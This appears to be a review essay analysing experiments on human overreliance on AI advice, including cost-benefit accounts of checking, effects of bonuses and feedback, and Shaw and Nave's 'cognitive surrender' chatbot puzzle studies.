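Participants earned $4 for 20 minutes, or 20 cents a minute. At that rate, 9 cents pays for 27 seconds of checking and 0.18 cents for about half a second. If money were all that mattered, people would have hardly checked for the 1-cent bonus. The first study offered no bonus, yet highlighting the path still led them to catch more errors. Evidently they cared about being right, or enjoyed the mazes, as a few mentioned.

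Raising the bonus fiftyfold, from 1 cent to 50 cents, reduced the odds of overreliance by a factor of only 2.5. Whether a cost-benefit account predicts this depends on how much people already cared about a correct answer, which nobody measured. Each participant saw only two wrong suggestions at each bonus level. Everyone also experienced both levels, so 1 cent may have felt more discouraging next to 50 than it would have by itself. Other experiments that paid people for accuracy, covered in the next section, had more mixed results.

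The fifth study tried to measure the value of saved effort directly. Seventy-six people repeatedly chose between a maze that paid 100 credits and came with only the AI's suggestion, and one that paid less but also came with an explanation. The credits they gave up showed how much they valued the explanation. They gave up about 19 more credits for a highlighted path than for written directions, and about 17 more for an explanation on a medium maze than on an easy one. On the medium mazes, 19 credits were worth about 2 cents.

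This is a good way to measure how much people value the explanation, because it doesn't depend on how often they overrely. However, participants earned credits for correct answers, and a highlighted path makes a correct answer more likely, so even someone who found thinking effortless could sensibly pay for the path. To isolate effort, the researchers would have had to pay the credits whether or not the answer was right.

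Need for cognition, or how much a person enjoys thinking, did not significantly change how much the highlighted path helped on hard mazes. On medium mazes, the highlighted path made less difference to people who enjoy thinking, as one would expect if they were already checking without it. However, this finding came from one of several analyses that Vasconcelos and colleagues tried after seeing the data.

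### Using a chatbot to add 27 and 56

People can weigh benefits against drawbacks and still misjudge the drawbacks. *The efficiency-gain illusion*, published in May 2026, reports three studies with 2,691 participants on small tasks such as adding 27 and 56, naming an Olympic medalist or writing a thank-you message. People could do each task themselves or ask a chatbot. People asked in advance said they would prefer to use AI for 33% of the tasks, but a separate group that did the tasks used it for 47%. On the easier half of the tasks, the figures were 20% and 38%.

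The second study compared predictions about time and effort with what happened when the researchers randomly assigned people to work with or without AI:

| | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Time alone | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| Time with AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Time saved | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |
| Effort alone (7-point scale) | 2.66 | 2.36 |
| Effort with AI | 1.76 | 1.74 |
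| Effort saved | 0.90 | 0.62 |

People expected AI to save seven times as much time as it did. On the easier tasks it slowed them down by ten seconds, because typing a prompt and reading the reply took longer than doing the sum. Their expectations about effort were much closer. AI saved them about two-thirds as much effort as they expected.

That finding conflicts with the paper's other two studies, in which people who used AI reported slightly more effort than those who didn't. But people in those studies chose whether to use AI, and those who chose it may have been the ones who found the task hard. The second study is better evidence because it assigned people at random. It suggests that someone who uses a chatbot to add two numbers may be spending a few extra seconds to avoid a little thinking. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much the person cares about saving time compared with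 avoiding effort.

Practice with AI didn't correct the mistake. In the third study, people who first had to do two tasks with AI used it for 44.5% of later easy tasks, compared with 27.7% for people who first worked alone. They were also less inclined to agree that working alone was faster. Learning from experience how much time and effort each method took should have had the opposite effect. They may have kept using the method they started with, as people often do, and judged it favourably afterwards.

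These studies don't show automation bias, because they didn't measure whether people accepted wrong answers, and some people used AI only to double-check their own answers. The participants also earned nothing extra for speed or accuracy. But the same misjudgment could affect checking. Suppose checking an answer by working it out alone is worth 54 cents to someone and takes 50 cents' worth of time and effort. If they overestimate the time and effort at 60 cents, they will skip a check that was worth making.

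### Whether beliefs rescue the account

The strict cost-benefit version holds that people check when the expected gain actually exceeds the cost. Some people use a chatbot to save time on sums that they could do faster themselves, which is evidence against the corresponding claim about when people use AI. A defender can instead make the weaker claim that people check when they *believe* the gain exceeds the cost. This is more plausible but much harder to refute, because it is easy to find beliefs about the formula's four quantities that would make any failure to check reasonable. People may have thought that the aid was infallible, that they wouldn't spot an error anyway, that errors didn't matter or that checking would take too long.

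Before the maze studies, Vasconcelos and colleagues preregistered two similar experiments in which people answered questions about Wikipedia passages, which were one paragraph long in the easy version and five in the hard one. They saw no large effect and stopped early. They think the hard version wasn't really hard because people could skim the five paragraphs for keywords. They may well be right, since many participants wrote that they had skimmed or searched. But if effort counts as high only when it changes people's behaviour, no experiment can show that effort doesn't matter. They interpret cognitive forcing just as flexibly, suggesting in one place that it makes the task harder and in another that it makes relying on the AI take more effort.

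The remedy is to ask people about their beliefs beforehand, as *The efficiency-gain illusion* did for time and effort. But that paper compared group averages, so it doesn't show whether the people who most overestimated the savings also used AI the most. For automation bias, researchers would need to ask each person how often they think the aid errs, how likely they think they are to notice, and how long they think a check would take, then test whether the answers predict who checks.

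Even that would leave cause and effect unclear, as with Skitka's students, whose opinions of the aid may have come from how they used it. It would be better to change people's beliefs experimentally. Lijo points out that a person who trusts an AI too much and a person who sees little at stake will both check too briefly, and that an experimenter could tell them apart by varying the stakes or telling people the AI's true error rate. An experimenter could also test beliefs about effort by having a random half of the participants time themselves making a few checks before the main task. If they then checked more than the others, they had been checking too little because they overestimated the effort. If they learned that a check takes five seconds, knew how often the AI was wrong, stood to lose real money and still didn't check, that would be strong evidence against the cost-benefit version.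 Its defenders could only reply that people find five seconds of thought extremely unpleasant, which is the low-motivation version.

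## Paying people to catch the AI's errors

Paying people reduced overreliance in the mazes. The low-motivation and cost-benefit versions of the effort-saving explanation predict this result, but the limited-capacity version does not. Whether paying people works elsewhere should depend partly on the size of the reward and on what people believe about the AI.

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, give a formula for a person who can either accept an AI's answer or work it out alone. P_AI and P_H are the chances that the AI and the person are right, γ is the reward for a right answer, β is the penalty for a wrong one, and λ is the effort of working it out, valued in money. The person accepts the AI's answer when

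P_AI ≥ P_H − λ / (γ + β).

Suppose a person would be right 80% of the time and the AI 70%, and avoiding the effort of working out an answer is worth 3 cents to the person. If a right answer pays 10 cents and a wrong one carries no penalty, doing the work is worth 8 − 3 = 5 cents on average, while accepting the AI's answer is worth 7. The person therefore accepts the AI's answer, even though their own would be more likely to be right. If a right answer pays 50 cents, doing the work is worth 40 − 3 = 37 cents and accepting the AI's answer is worth 35, so the person does the work.

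But a bonus gives people no reason to check the AI's answers if they believe the AI is more accurate than they are. A bonus can therefore fail even when it is large and people have mental capacity to spare.

### Emissions figures and a 75p prize

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. (The researchers wrote the figures themselves so that they could control the errors.) Each person saw ten tables, each with a figure for one year and one type of emissions, and marked the figure correct or incorrect. The researchers varied three things at random:

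- *Typing:* half the participants had to type the right figure whenever they marked one incorrect.
- *First impressions:* the AI's first three figures were either all right or all wrong.
- *Bonus:* half the participants learned just before starting that the most accurate 10% would earn £0.75 on top of the basic £1.95.

Only the last seven tables counted towards the results, and the AI was wrong on four of them.

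The bonus had no meaningful effect on accuracy, on how many errors people missed or on how many correct figures they wrongly flagged. The first three figures made no difference either. But people who had to type a correction flagged fewer figures and missed more of the AI's errors, as the effort-saving explanation predicts.

They were also slightly more accurate overall, at 68% against 66%, which the abstract of the 2026 journal version omits. The gain is about one extra right answer for every seven people, and it was not significant once Beck and colleagues adjusted for participants' characteristics. But it means that the typing requirement prevented at least as many false alarms as genuine corrections. People may have dropped the flags they were least sure of. Or having to supply the right figure may have made them recheck the table, where some found that the AI was right.

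Attitudes to AI predicted performance best. About 1,200 participants had answered six questions on AI and automation a week earlier. Those with less favourable views missed fewer errors and were more accurate, but they also wrongly flagged more correct figures. Since the AI was wrong on four of the seven scored tables, a general readiness to flag was bound to improve accuracy. Someone who flagged everything would have scored 57%, compared with 43% for someone who accepted everything. If the AI had been right nine times in ten, the same scepticism might well have made people less accurate.

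### A few seconds of typing

Typing a number is a trivial amount of work, so it may seem odd that it mattered when money did not. But the prize was worth less than it looks. If everyone had the same chance of winning, it was worth

0.10 × 75p = 7.5p per person, or 0.75p a table.

Participants earned £1.95 for about nine minutes on the tables, plus the time they spent on the instructions. At that rate, 0.75p pays for two or three seconds, roughly the time it takes to type a number. Even 0.75p overstates what most people stood to gain from taking more care over one table. The average participant got about two of the seven scored tables wrong, so one more correct answer probably wouldn't have put them in the top tenth.

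The typing, on the other hand, was certain and immediate, and only one of the two answers required it. The prize rewarded people as much for accepting a correct figure as for flagging a wrong one, so it didn't push them towards either answer.

This is a rather narrow kind of effort saving, because the typing requirement makes it more work to report an error but not to find one. Some participants may not have been misled by the AI, but noticed that a figure was wrong and let it pass to avoid the typing. Survey respondents similarly learn to answer "no" when "yes" brings more questions.

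There is little sign that the people who missed errors were rushing. Participants spent an average of 55 seconds on a table whether they judged it correctly or not. Their knowledge seems to have mattered more. They caught 82% of errors where the AI garbled a number, and about 77% of those where it took a number from the wrong year or category. They caught 31% of the errors that required understanding the reporting rules. On one table the AI's figure was correct, but recognising this required knowing two ways of accounting for purchased electricity, and only 21% of people got it right.

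Beck and colleagues suggest that the bonus may have failed because participants were already doing their best. That is plausible for the errors that depended on the reporting rules. It would be worth knowing whether the bonus helped with the simpler errors, which people knew enough to catch but still missed about one time in five.

### Losing money by answering

Beck's task required people to give a verdict, but participants could decline to answer in the experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, by Chiara Marcoccia, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro. The 3,132 participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong, so that following its advice would rarely be a good idea.

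Studies 2 to 4 varied the pay. Paid participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for saying they didn't know. In Studies 2 and 3 people could ask for the AI's advice, while in Study 4 it appeared automatically.

| Share of questions | "Don't know", unpaid | "Don't know", paid | Correct, unpaid | Correct, paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no AI | 17% | 21% | 28% | 33% |
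| Study 2, with AI | 1% | 2% | 10% | 17% |
| Study 3, no AI | 32% | 41% | 28% | 27% |
| Study 3, with AI | 2% | 8% | 11% | 16% |
| Study 4, no AI | 35% | 39% | 27% | 27% |
| Study 4, with AI | 1% | 7% | 7% | 14% |

The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reported that paying people for accuracy raised it from 9% to 16%, compared with 27% without AI. Admissions of ignorance rose from 3% to 8%, compared with 44% without AI. The 44% comes from an earlier experiment in which nobody was paid for accuracy. In Study 3, which produced the 8%, the comparable figure for paid people without AI was 41%. By either comparison, people using AI admitted ignorance far less often, even when paid for accuracy.

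Pay made people follow the AI's advice less, and in Study 3 they asked for it on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3. In Studies 3 and 4, pay closed about a third of the accuracy gap between people with and without AI, although it didn't improve the accuracy of those without it. So pay hadn't improved anyone's memory for films, and the people with AI must have known some right answers that they would otherwise have given up. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that AI changes people's willingness to use their judgment, not their capacity. That is a reasonable explanation for the third of the gap that pay closed, but it doesn't explain the rest.

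Saving effort is a poor explanation for the rest, because "I don't know" was the easiest answer available. Even a blank box counted. In Study 2, paid participants with AI got 17% of the questions right, declined 2% and got 81% wrong, so on average they lost

6 × 10 cents × (0.81 − 0.17) ≈ 38 cents.

Paid people without AI lost about 8 cents. Anyone who left all six boxes blank would have lost nothing. The people with AI clicked for advice on most questions, read it and typed an answer, and all this extra work cost them money. (A defender of effort saving could reply that people felt obliged to answer, and that copying the AI was the easiest way to produce something.)

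Participants' beliefs about their own accuracy explain it better. With these payments, answering makes sense for anyone who is more than 50% sure. Paid participants with AI reported an average confidence of 74 out of 100, and if they had been right 74% of the time, they would have earned an average of nearly 5 cents per answer. They were trying to make money but greatly overestimated how often they would be right.

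### A month's income for a right answer

Ten cents is a small reward, and economists have long suspected that people reason better when the stakes are high. *Cognitive Biases* (Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 1,236 students in Nairobi, where the researchers could afford a large prize. A right answer could earn some students $1.30 and others $130, more than the typical student's monthly income. Every student had first answered questions on a different task for no bonus.

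The tasks were standard ones that produce predictable mistakes, and none involved an AI. They included two bat-and-ball type puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, working out the chance of cancer after a positive scan, choosing which cards to turn over to test a rule, and estimating a quantity after seeing an arbitrary number.

The $130 prize made students spend about 40% longer on a question than the $1.30 prize did. Scores improved significantly only on the reflection puzzles, from 38% correct to 48%. On the abstract versions of the cancer and card problems, the margins of error rule out a gain of more than about four percentage points. Students offered the $1.30 prize scored about the same as those offered no bonus and spent about as long on each question.

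The estimation task most resembles taking advice. Each student first saw a number near 20 or near 80, depending on their phone number and year of birth, and said whether the true quantity was higher or lower. They then gave an estimate. A number ten points higher raised the estimate by about five points, whether the prize was $1.30 or $130. The students knew the number was meaningless. An AI's figure is usually informative, so people have better reason to be swayed by it and presumably find it even harder to ignore when it is wrong.

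Enke and colleagues suggest that effort helps with the bat-and-ball puzzle because the tempting answer is easy to disprove, while the other problems require "the right way of looking at the problem". In their data, an extra minute spent on a question was associated with only about a one-percentage-point higher chance of getting it right. Sixty-eight researchers and students who forecast the results had predicted that higher pay would help much more, improving performance by about 25% with each increase.

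This distinction fits the AI experiments quite well. In the mazes, a bonus helped people catch the AI's errors, which anyone could see by following the highlighted path until it crossed a wall. But someone who doesn't know how companies account for purchased electricity could study an emissions table for hours without finding the error.

### Paying for the work instead of the answer

Small payments can have large effects when they reward a particular action. Holstein and colleagues gave 180 people five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images. For each image, people saw the AI's label and its confidence, and chose whether to accept the label or classify the image themselves. One group earned 6p for every right answer. A second earned 3p, plus 3p if they had classified the image themselves. A third earned 3p, plus 6p if they had classified the image themselves and the AI was unsure.

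| | 6p for any right answer | Bonus on every image | Bonus where the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's label without trying | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |

Three pence was enough to change what people did on more than a third of the images, so people in online experiments can respond to small sums. But accuracy hardly changed. Holstein and colleagues report both changes in accuracy as highly significant, though their test seems to treat statistical weights as extra participants. Judging by the effect sizes, with 60 people in each group, a difference of one percentage point would arise by chance more than half the time, whereas the fall in reliance is far too large to be due to chance.

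Some people collected the bonus by choosing to classify an image and then copying the AI's label. Holstein and colleagues estimate that this was most common when every image came with a bonus. Their measure probably overstates how often this happened, because it counts any answer that matched the AI's, including honest ones. But several participants described doing it.

*Closing the Motivation Gap* (2026), a study of misleading images on social media, compares the two kinds of payment directly. It offered some people $1 a post for starting a reverse image search, whatever they then concluded, and others $1 for judging the post correctly. It reports that incentives improved both checking and judgment. The possible bonus of $4 was twice the basic pay, and almost anyone can do a reverse image search. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a mathematical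 model, in which a reward for checking helps most with workers who are moderately good at checking but have little reason to do it.

Financial incentives can also increase reliance on an algorithm. In *Incentives, Framing, and Trust in AI*, Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues had almost 1,500 people estimate prices with algorithmic advice, and those with financial incentives relied on it more than those on fixed pay. Holstein's formula can't produce this result, because in it a larger reward only makes doing the work more attractive. People on fixed pay must have had some other reason to rely less on the advice, such as enjoying the guessing or not bothering to take the advice into account. If the advice was good, relying on it more was the right response to the incentives. A study that measures only how often people follow an AI could mistake this greater reliance for a failure of incentives.

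### When nothing seems to need checking

The size of the bonus explains some of the weak results, including Beck's, but not all. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind team had people judge whether AI-written sentences were factually accurate. Raters who got at least 80% right, over six or more sentences, earned double their hourly pay. The bonus did not significantly raise overall accuracy, whether people worked alone or with an AI assistant.

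On sentences that the assistant misjudged, the bonus raised the accuracy of people working alone from 61% to 67%, though this improvement was only just significant and was one of many comparisons. People who saw the assistant's evidence, reasoning and verdict still did much worse on those sentences than people working alone, and the gap was if anything wider with the bonus. So the bonus apparently helped raters on hard sentences, but not when an AI had given them an answer. When the assistant showed search results and quotations but no verdict, raters showed no sign of overreliance with or without the bonus.

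The bonus also slowed people down. This may be partly because the bonus rule made doing fewer sentences a good strategy, even for someone who took no more care over each. A rater who is right 70% of the time has a 42% chance of reaching 80% accuracy over six sentences, but only a 19% chance over 25, which is roughly the number people did in an hour.

In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. That is sensible if a confident AI is usually right, but it would mean that a bonus does little to help people catch the AI's confident errors. The finding also fits the film questions, where people who received advice were confident but wrong. Overall, though, the fact-checkers gave the AI too little weight, mainly because they overrated their own judgment.

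Feedback might lead people to doubt the AI. Beck and colleagues describe no feedback during the task, so people who failed to notice the AI's three early errors had no way of learning about them. In the Berlin simulator, where the alarm stayed red until students found the right repair, an early wrong diagnosis did make them check more. An experiment with reasoning puzzles added pay and feedback together, so their effects are hard to separate.

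Reminding people of the money may matter too. In the film experiments, the payments had no significant effect on how often people said "I don't know" in Study 2, which mentioned them once, but had a significant effect in Study 3, which mentioned them before every question. Beck and colleagues also mentioned their prize once.

Few experiments can help settle this, because most don't vary pay. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026), a review of research on people making decisions with AI, found that 47 of 88 papers mentioned both basic pay and a bonus, but if everyone can earn the bonus, researchers can't tell what people would do without it. Pilots for *ChatBench* (2025), which tested people answering questions with a chatbot, compared results with and without a bonus. Average accuracy was higher with a bonus of 10 cents per right answer in 19 of 27 comparisons, though nine of those 27 involved people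 working without the chatbot. *Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives*, a trial registered for the week of 30 September 2026, uses three levels of pay and an AI that is right two-thirds of the time.

A more direct test would vary participants' doubt about the AI as well as their pay. Researchers could tell half the participants that three of the AI's next ten answers are wrong, without saying which, and offer half of each group a good bonus for accuracy. If the bonus improved accuracy only among those who knew about the errors, the others had been willing to check but had seen no need. If it improved accuracy in neither group, the researchers could show participants the wrong answers one at a time and ask what was wrong with each, to find out whether anyone could identify the errors.

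## Reasoning puzzles with a chatbot at hand

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments, with 1,372 participants, on how people use AI advice to solve puzzles like those in Frederick's Cognitive Reflection Test. Most participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others.

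Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave, of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, released the work as a preprint in January 2026. They argue that effort saving does not fully explain their results and that dual-process theory needs a third system to account for them.

### A third system outside the head

Dual-process theories assume that thinking happens in the head. Shaw and Nave add "System 3", which is reasoning that a machine does and a person draws on. In their account, an answer can come from intuition, deliberation, the machine, or a mix of these.

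Shaw and Nave also distinguish two ways of using the machine. Cognitive offloading, a term they take from Risko and Gilbert (2016), means handing a limited task to a tool while staying in charge of the problem. Cognitive surrender means adopting the machine's answer as one's own with little or no scrutiny. For example, someone who sets up the equation for the bat-and-ball puzzle and asks a chatbot to solve it is offloading, while someone who pastes in the whole puzzle and copies the reply has surrendered. Shaw and Nave accept that surrender can be sensible when the machine is better at the task.

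The distinction is hard to apply from outside because it depends on what a person is thinking. Shaw and Nave use satnavs to illustrate both sides of it. They list following Google Maps through unfamiliar streets among the habits that go beyond saving effort and amount to surrender, but later give navigating by GPS as an example of offloading. Both could be right, depending on whether the driver is still thinking about the route, but a researcher would need more evidence of that than the route itself.

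### A chatbot that was right half the time

In the first study, 359 people came to a university laboratory and attempted seven reworded puzzles with no countdown. 121 worked alone, and 238 had ChatGPT available beside each puzzle. For each puzzle, the chatbot gave either the right answer or the tempting wrong one at random, with a short explanation.

| | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|
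| Opened the chatbot | 54.4% | 52.8% |
| Followed its answer after opening it | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Solved the puzzle (everyone with access) | 71.0% | 31.5% |

People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Shaw and Nave assigned access at random, so the chatbot's wrong answers clearly harmed performance, even though participants had only one task and no deadline.

But the 79.8% overstates the harm, because many people would have given the tempting answer anyway. Someone who had settled on 10 cents, opened the chatbot to make sure and saw "10 cents" counts as having followed it. A rough correction is possible. When the chatbot was wrong, having access to it lowered accuracy by 45.8 − 31.5 = 14.3 points, although people opened it for only 52.8% of those puzzles. If it affected only the puzzles for which they opened it, its effect on those was

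14.3 / 0.528 ≈ 27 points.

Out of every 100 times people opened the chatbot and it was wrong, they gave its answer about 80 times, but it probably kept them from answering correctly only about 27 times.

Shaw and Nave describe surrender as overriding both intuition and deliberation, but the chatbot's wrong answers were the intuitive ones. Only its right answers could override a wrong intuition, and those helped people. Hardly anyone would have concluded on their own that the ball cost 37 cents, so if the chatbot had given that answer, the experiment would have separated its influence from that of intuition much more clearly.

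People with the chatbot also reported more confidence, averaging 77.0 out of 100 compared with 65.3 for those without it. Shaw and Nave emphasise that this happened even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. The chatbot was still slightly more accurate than the average participant, and some of the extra confidence was justified, since people with access solved about 51% of the puzzles, compared with 46% for people working alone.

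The participants also had no way of knowing how bad it was. Suppose a person thinks their first answer has a 60% chance of being right and that ChatGPT is right 90% of the time. They open it and see the same answer. Even if the two would always make the same mistake when both are wrong, the person should now believe that the answer is right with probability

(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1) = 0.93,

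provided that the chatbot's errors are independent of their own. They weren't independent here, because the researchers had made the chatbot's errors match the mistakes people tend to make. But a participant had little reason to suspect this, and someone who is 93% sure may reasonably not bother to check.

### Thirty seconds a puzzle

The second study tested the effect of time pressure on 485 people, some in the laboratory and some online. About half had 30 seconds for each puzzle and the rest had unlimited time. Everyone could use the chatbot for all but one puzzle, which they worked on alone for comparison.

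The countdown did not increase people's reliance on the chatbot, contrary to what the limited-capacity version implies. People with the countdown opened the chatbot for 49.9% of puzzles, compared with 53.9% for people without it. When the chatbot was wrong, those with the countdown followed it 72.3% of the time, compared with 74.6% for those without.

This is weaker evidence against that version than it looks, because the countdown made it harder to ask for help as well as to think. Opening a chatbot, asking a question and reading the reply can use up much of 30 seconds. Someone in a real hurry could save more time by typing the first answer that came to mind.

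Shaw and Nave then pooled all three studies and did find more surrender under time pressure. They looked at the occasions when people had opened the chatbot and it was wrong, and sorted the answers into three kinds. (They report the size of the changes, from which the first column below follows approximately.)

| | No countdown, pay or feedback | 30-second countdown | Pay and feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
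| Gave the chatbot's wrong answer | about 76% | 80% | 58% |
| Rejected it and were right | about 18% | 6% | 37% |
| Rejected it and were still wrong | about 6% | 14% | 5% |

They estimate that the countdown multiplied the odds of surrender by 3.19 (95% interval 1.03 to 9.88), but this compares only the first two rows. The share of people who gave the chatbot's answer rose by about four points, while the share who rejected it and got the puzzle right fell by about 12. Most of the change therefore came from people who rejected the chatbot's answer but failed to solve the puzzle in time, which isn't surrender in any ordinary sense.

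The pooled figure of 80% also differs from the second study's own 72.3%. The two analyses must have treated some answers differently, perhaps those where time ran out.

Shaw and Nave also conclude that a correct chatbot buffers people against time pressure, but the pooled data show no sign of this across everyone who had access to it. The countdown lowered accuracy by 13.5 points both when people worked alone and when they had a correct chatbot available. The correct chatbot did make people more accurate with or without a countdown. Under the countdown, people who used it at least twice solved 71.3% of puzzles when it was right, while people working alone solved 32.6%.

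### Twenty cents and instant feedback

In the third study, 450 people worked on the puzzles online. Just over half earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had got it right. The others received no bonus or feedback.

| | No pay or feedback | Pay and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected the chatbot's wrong answer after opening it | 20.0% | 42.3% |
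| Followed its right answer after opening it | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Solved the puzzle they did alone | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Solved the puzzle when the chatbot was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Solved the puzzle when the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

Shaw and Nave interpret this as people re-engaging System 2 and checking the chatbot more. People became better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, but they also became much better at solving the puzzles without it, and anyone who has solved a puzzle can see that a different answer is wrong. Without pay and feedback, people with a wrong chatbot available solved 72% as many puzzles as they did alone (30.7 / 42.4), compared with 71% when they had pay and feedback (45.5 / 64.2). The solo figures are imprecise because they come from one puzzle per person, but there is no sign that pay and feedback reduced the proportional damage from bad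 advice.

This still fits an effort-saving explanation. If people tried harder at the puzzles, they would have caught more of the chatbot's mistakes. It is also evidence against the limited-capacity version, at least for the people who improved.

The money probably didn't cause most of this improvement. A very large prize in Enke's Nairobi experiment raised scores on similar puzzles by only ten points, while the gain on the solo puzzle here was 22. Feedback, unlike money, teaches people about the puzzles. Someone who answers "10 cents" and is told it is wrong learns that the puzzles contain a trick and, if the chatbot gave the same answer, that the chatbot makes the same mistake.

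Jones and colleagues tested feedback without that bonus. Participants answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and facts, then discussed five of them with a chatbot that argued for one of the two possible answers. It always argued for the right answer with some participants and the wrong one with others. Everyone had to talk to it, so the results don't depend on who chose to. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to rely on the accurate chatbot much more than the inaccurate one (67% of the time against 21%). Without feedback, the inaccurate chatbot persuaded them 48% of the time and the accurate one 38%.

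Feedback can therefore make a large difference without a bonus. But these participants had an easier lesson to learn, because their bad chatbot was always wrong, while Shaw and Nave's was wrong about half the time, in no pattern. In the film experiments, which paid participants but gave them no feedback, people relied on the AI less but still followed a lot of bad advice.

Shaw and Nave think the third study also helps to separate surrender from a rule of thumb such as "chatbots are usually right". They reason that if people deferred because they thought the chatbot was accurate, seeing it fail should make them defer less. People did defer less, following 58% of its wrong answers instead of 80%. They still followed more than half, but each person saw only about three wrong answers in the session, mixed in with about three right ones. Years of finding ChatGPT useful might well outweigh that.

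### Opening the chatbot and examining its answer

To save effort, a person may ask the chatbot instead of working on the puzzle, and may then accept its reply without examining it. Only accepting the reply unexamined is automation bias, since asking for help is harmless if the person looks at the reply critically.

In the first study, people with a higher need for cognition were less likely to open the chatbot. A person one standard deviation above average had about 0.65 times the odds of opening it, so if the average person opened it for 53% of puzzles, this person would have opened it for roughly 42%. Once people had opened it, need for cognition didn't significantly predict whether they followed its answer (p = .41).

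This suggests that people who dislike thinking get more bad advice because they ask for more advice, and that they aren't much worse at judging it. Both claims are plausible, but the evidence for the second is weak. The odds ratio for following the chatbot's answers was 0.74, with an interval from 0.36 to 1.51. For someone who would otherwise follow 80% of the answers, that interval corresponds to following between about 59% and 86%, so the study could easily have missed a large effect.

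The pooled analysis did find an effect at the second step. When the chatbot was wrong, people one standard deviation higher in need for cognition had roughly half the odds of giving its answer rather than rejecting it and being right (an odds ratio of 0.46). With more data, effort saving seems to operate at both steps.

Even so, this comparison reflects how well people solve the puzzle as well as how much they doubt the chatbot. People who enjoy thinking may be better at puzzles they have probably done for fun. A two-minute intelligence test predicted resistance even more strongly (0.37). In the first study, need for cognition correlated only weakly with the other traits, including intelligence, so general ability probably doesn't explain all of its effect, but practice at this kind of puzzle might.

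It's also unclear whether need for cognition predicts chatbot use. It didn't significantly predict opening the chatbot in the second study (p = .10), and it didn't predict AI use in *The efficiency-gain illusion*.

Trust in AI was the most consistent predictor. In the first two studies, people who trusted AI more were more likely to open the chatbot and, once they had, to follow it. In the pooled data, the odds of surrender were more than four times as high for each one-standard-deviation increase in trust. This fits the cost-benefit version. But participants filled in the trust questionnaire after the puzzles, so some may have reported trusting AI because they had just relied on it.

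The easiest response to a bat-and-ball puzzle in this experiment is to type "10 cents" and move on, so opening the chatbot is also an odd way to save effort. People who asked it presumably wanted to be right and thought asking was easier than working out the answer. Like Payne's participants, they were trying to reach a given level of accuracy with less effort, which is much more sensible than not caring about accuracy.

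### Whether this goes beyond saving effort

Shaw and Nave write that surrender reflects "a reallocation of cognitive control rather than mere effort saving". On their account, a chatbot's fluent and confident answers carry an authority that makes people less vigilant, so they accept those answers by default. This is a claim about causes, but the three experiments didn't vary how fluent, confident or authoritative the answers were.

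Their main evidence is that people were more accurate when the chatbot was right than when it was wrong. In the pooled data, the odds of a correct answer were 16 times as high when it was right, and the gap remained large under time pressure and with pay and feedback. They call this gap the signature of cognitive surrender, but almost any use of advice produces one. It would disappear only if people ignored the chatbot or caught every mistake. Even a careful person who asks about only the hardest puzzles, reads the explanations and catches half of the errors will do better when the chatbot is right.

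The experiments' measure of surrender has a similar problem, because it classifies people by their answers. A participant who works through the chatbot's explanation line by line and misses the flaw counts as having surrendered. One who glances at the reply, ignores it and solves the puzzle alone counts as having offloaded the work. Dolan (2026), in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds*, reports that the findings suggest people tend to adopt computer-generated answers without critical thought. That may well be true of many participants, but the experiments didn't measure how critically anyone thought.

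To test the effect of a source's authority, a study has to keep the answer the same and change its source. Fabio, Rantuccio and Bruno (2026) did this in *The ChatGPT source cue shapes answer acceptance in a reasoning task*, in which 103 people judged whether 30 ready-made answers were correct. Half the answers were labelled "ChatGPT" and half "Computer". They included tempting wrong answers to reflection puzzles, correct answers to such puzzles, and correct answers to simple sums.

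People accepted slightly more answers with the ChatGPT label (68.0% against 63.4%), but the difference was clear only for the simple sums. The label did not significantly affect whether they accepted tempting wrong answers, which matter most to Shaw and Nave's account, so ChatGPT's name seems to add little authority there. However, the comparison was with another machine, and people may defer to anything called a computer.

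Fabio and colleagues also ran a pretest that casts doubt on whether these answers are easy to check. Thirty-five people judged the same answers without any label. They accepted only about half of the correct answers to the reflection puzzles, no better than chance, and rejected a little under two-thirds of the tempting wrong ones. Checking therefore takes many people more than brief effort, and some who followed Shaw and Nave's chatbot may have examined its answer and found nothing wrong.

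Comparisons with human advisers give more support to the idea that AI has a special influence on people. In their fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues found that people trusted AI advisers more than human ones (83% against 65%). But the human advisers were other participants making their own arguments, so the AI may have argued better. Klingbeil's trust game provides cleaner evidence because only the label on the advice changed, and people followed advice labelled as coming from an AI but not advice labelled as coming from an expert.

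If people do give AI extra authority, effort saving can't be the whole explanation. But the two explanations can both be true, because authority could lower the benefit people expect from checking, which the cost-benefit version already allows for.

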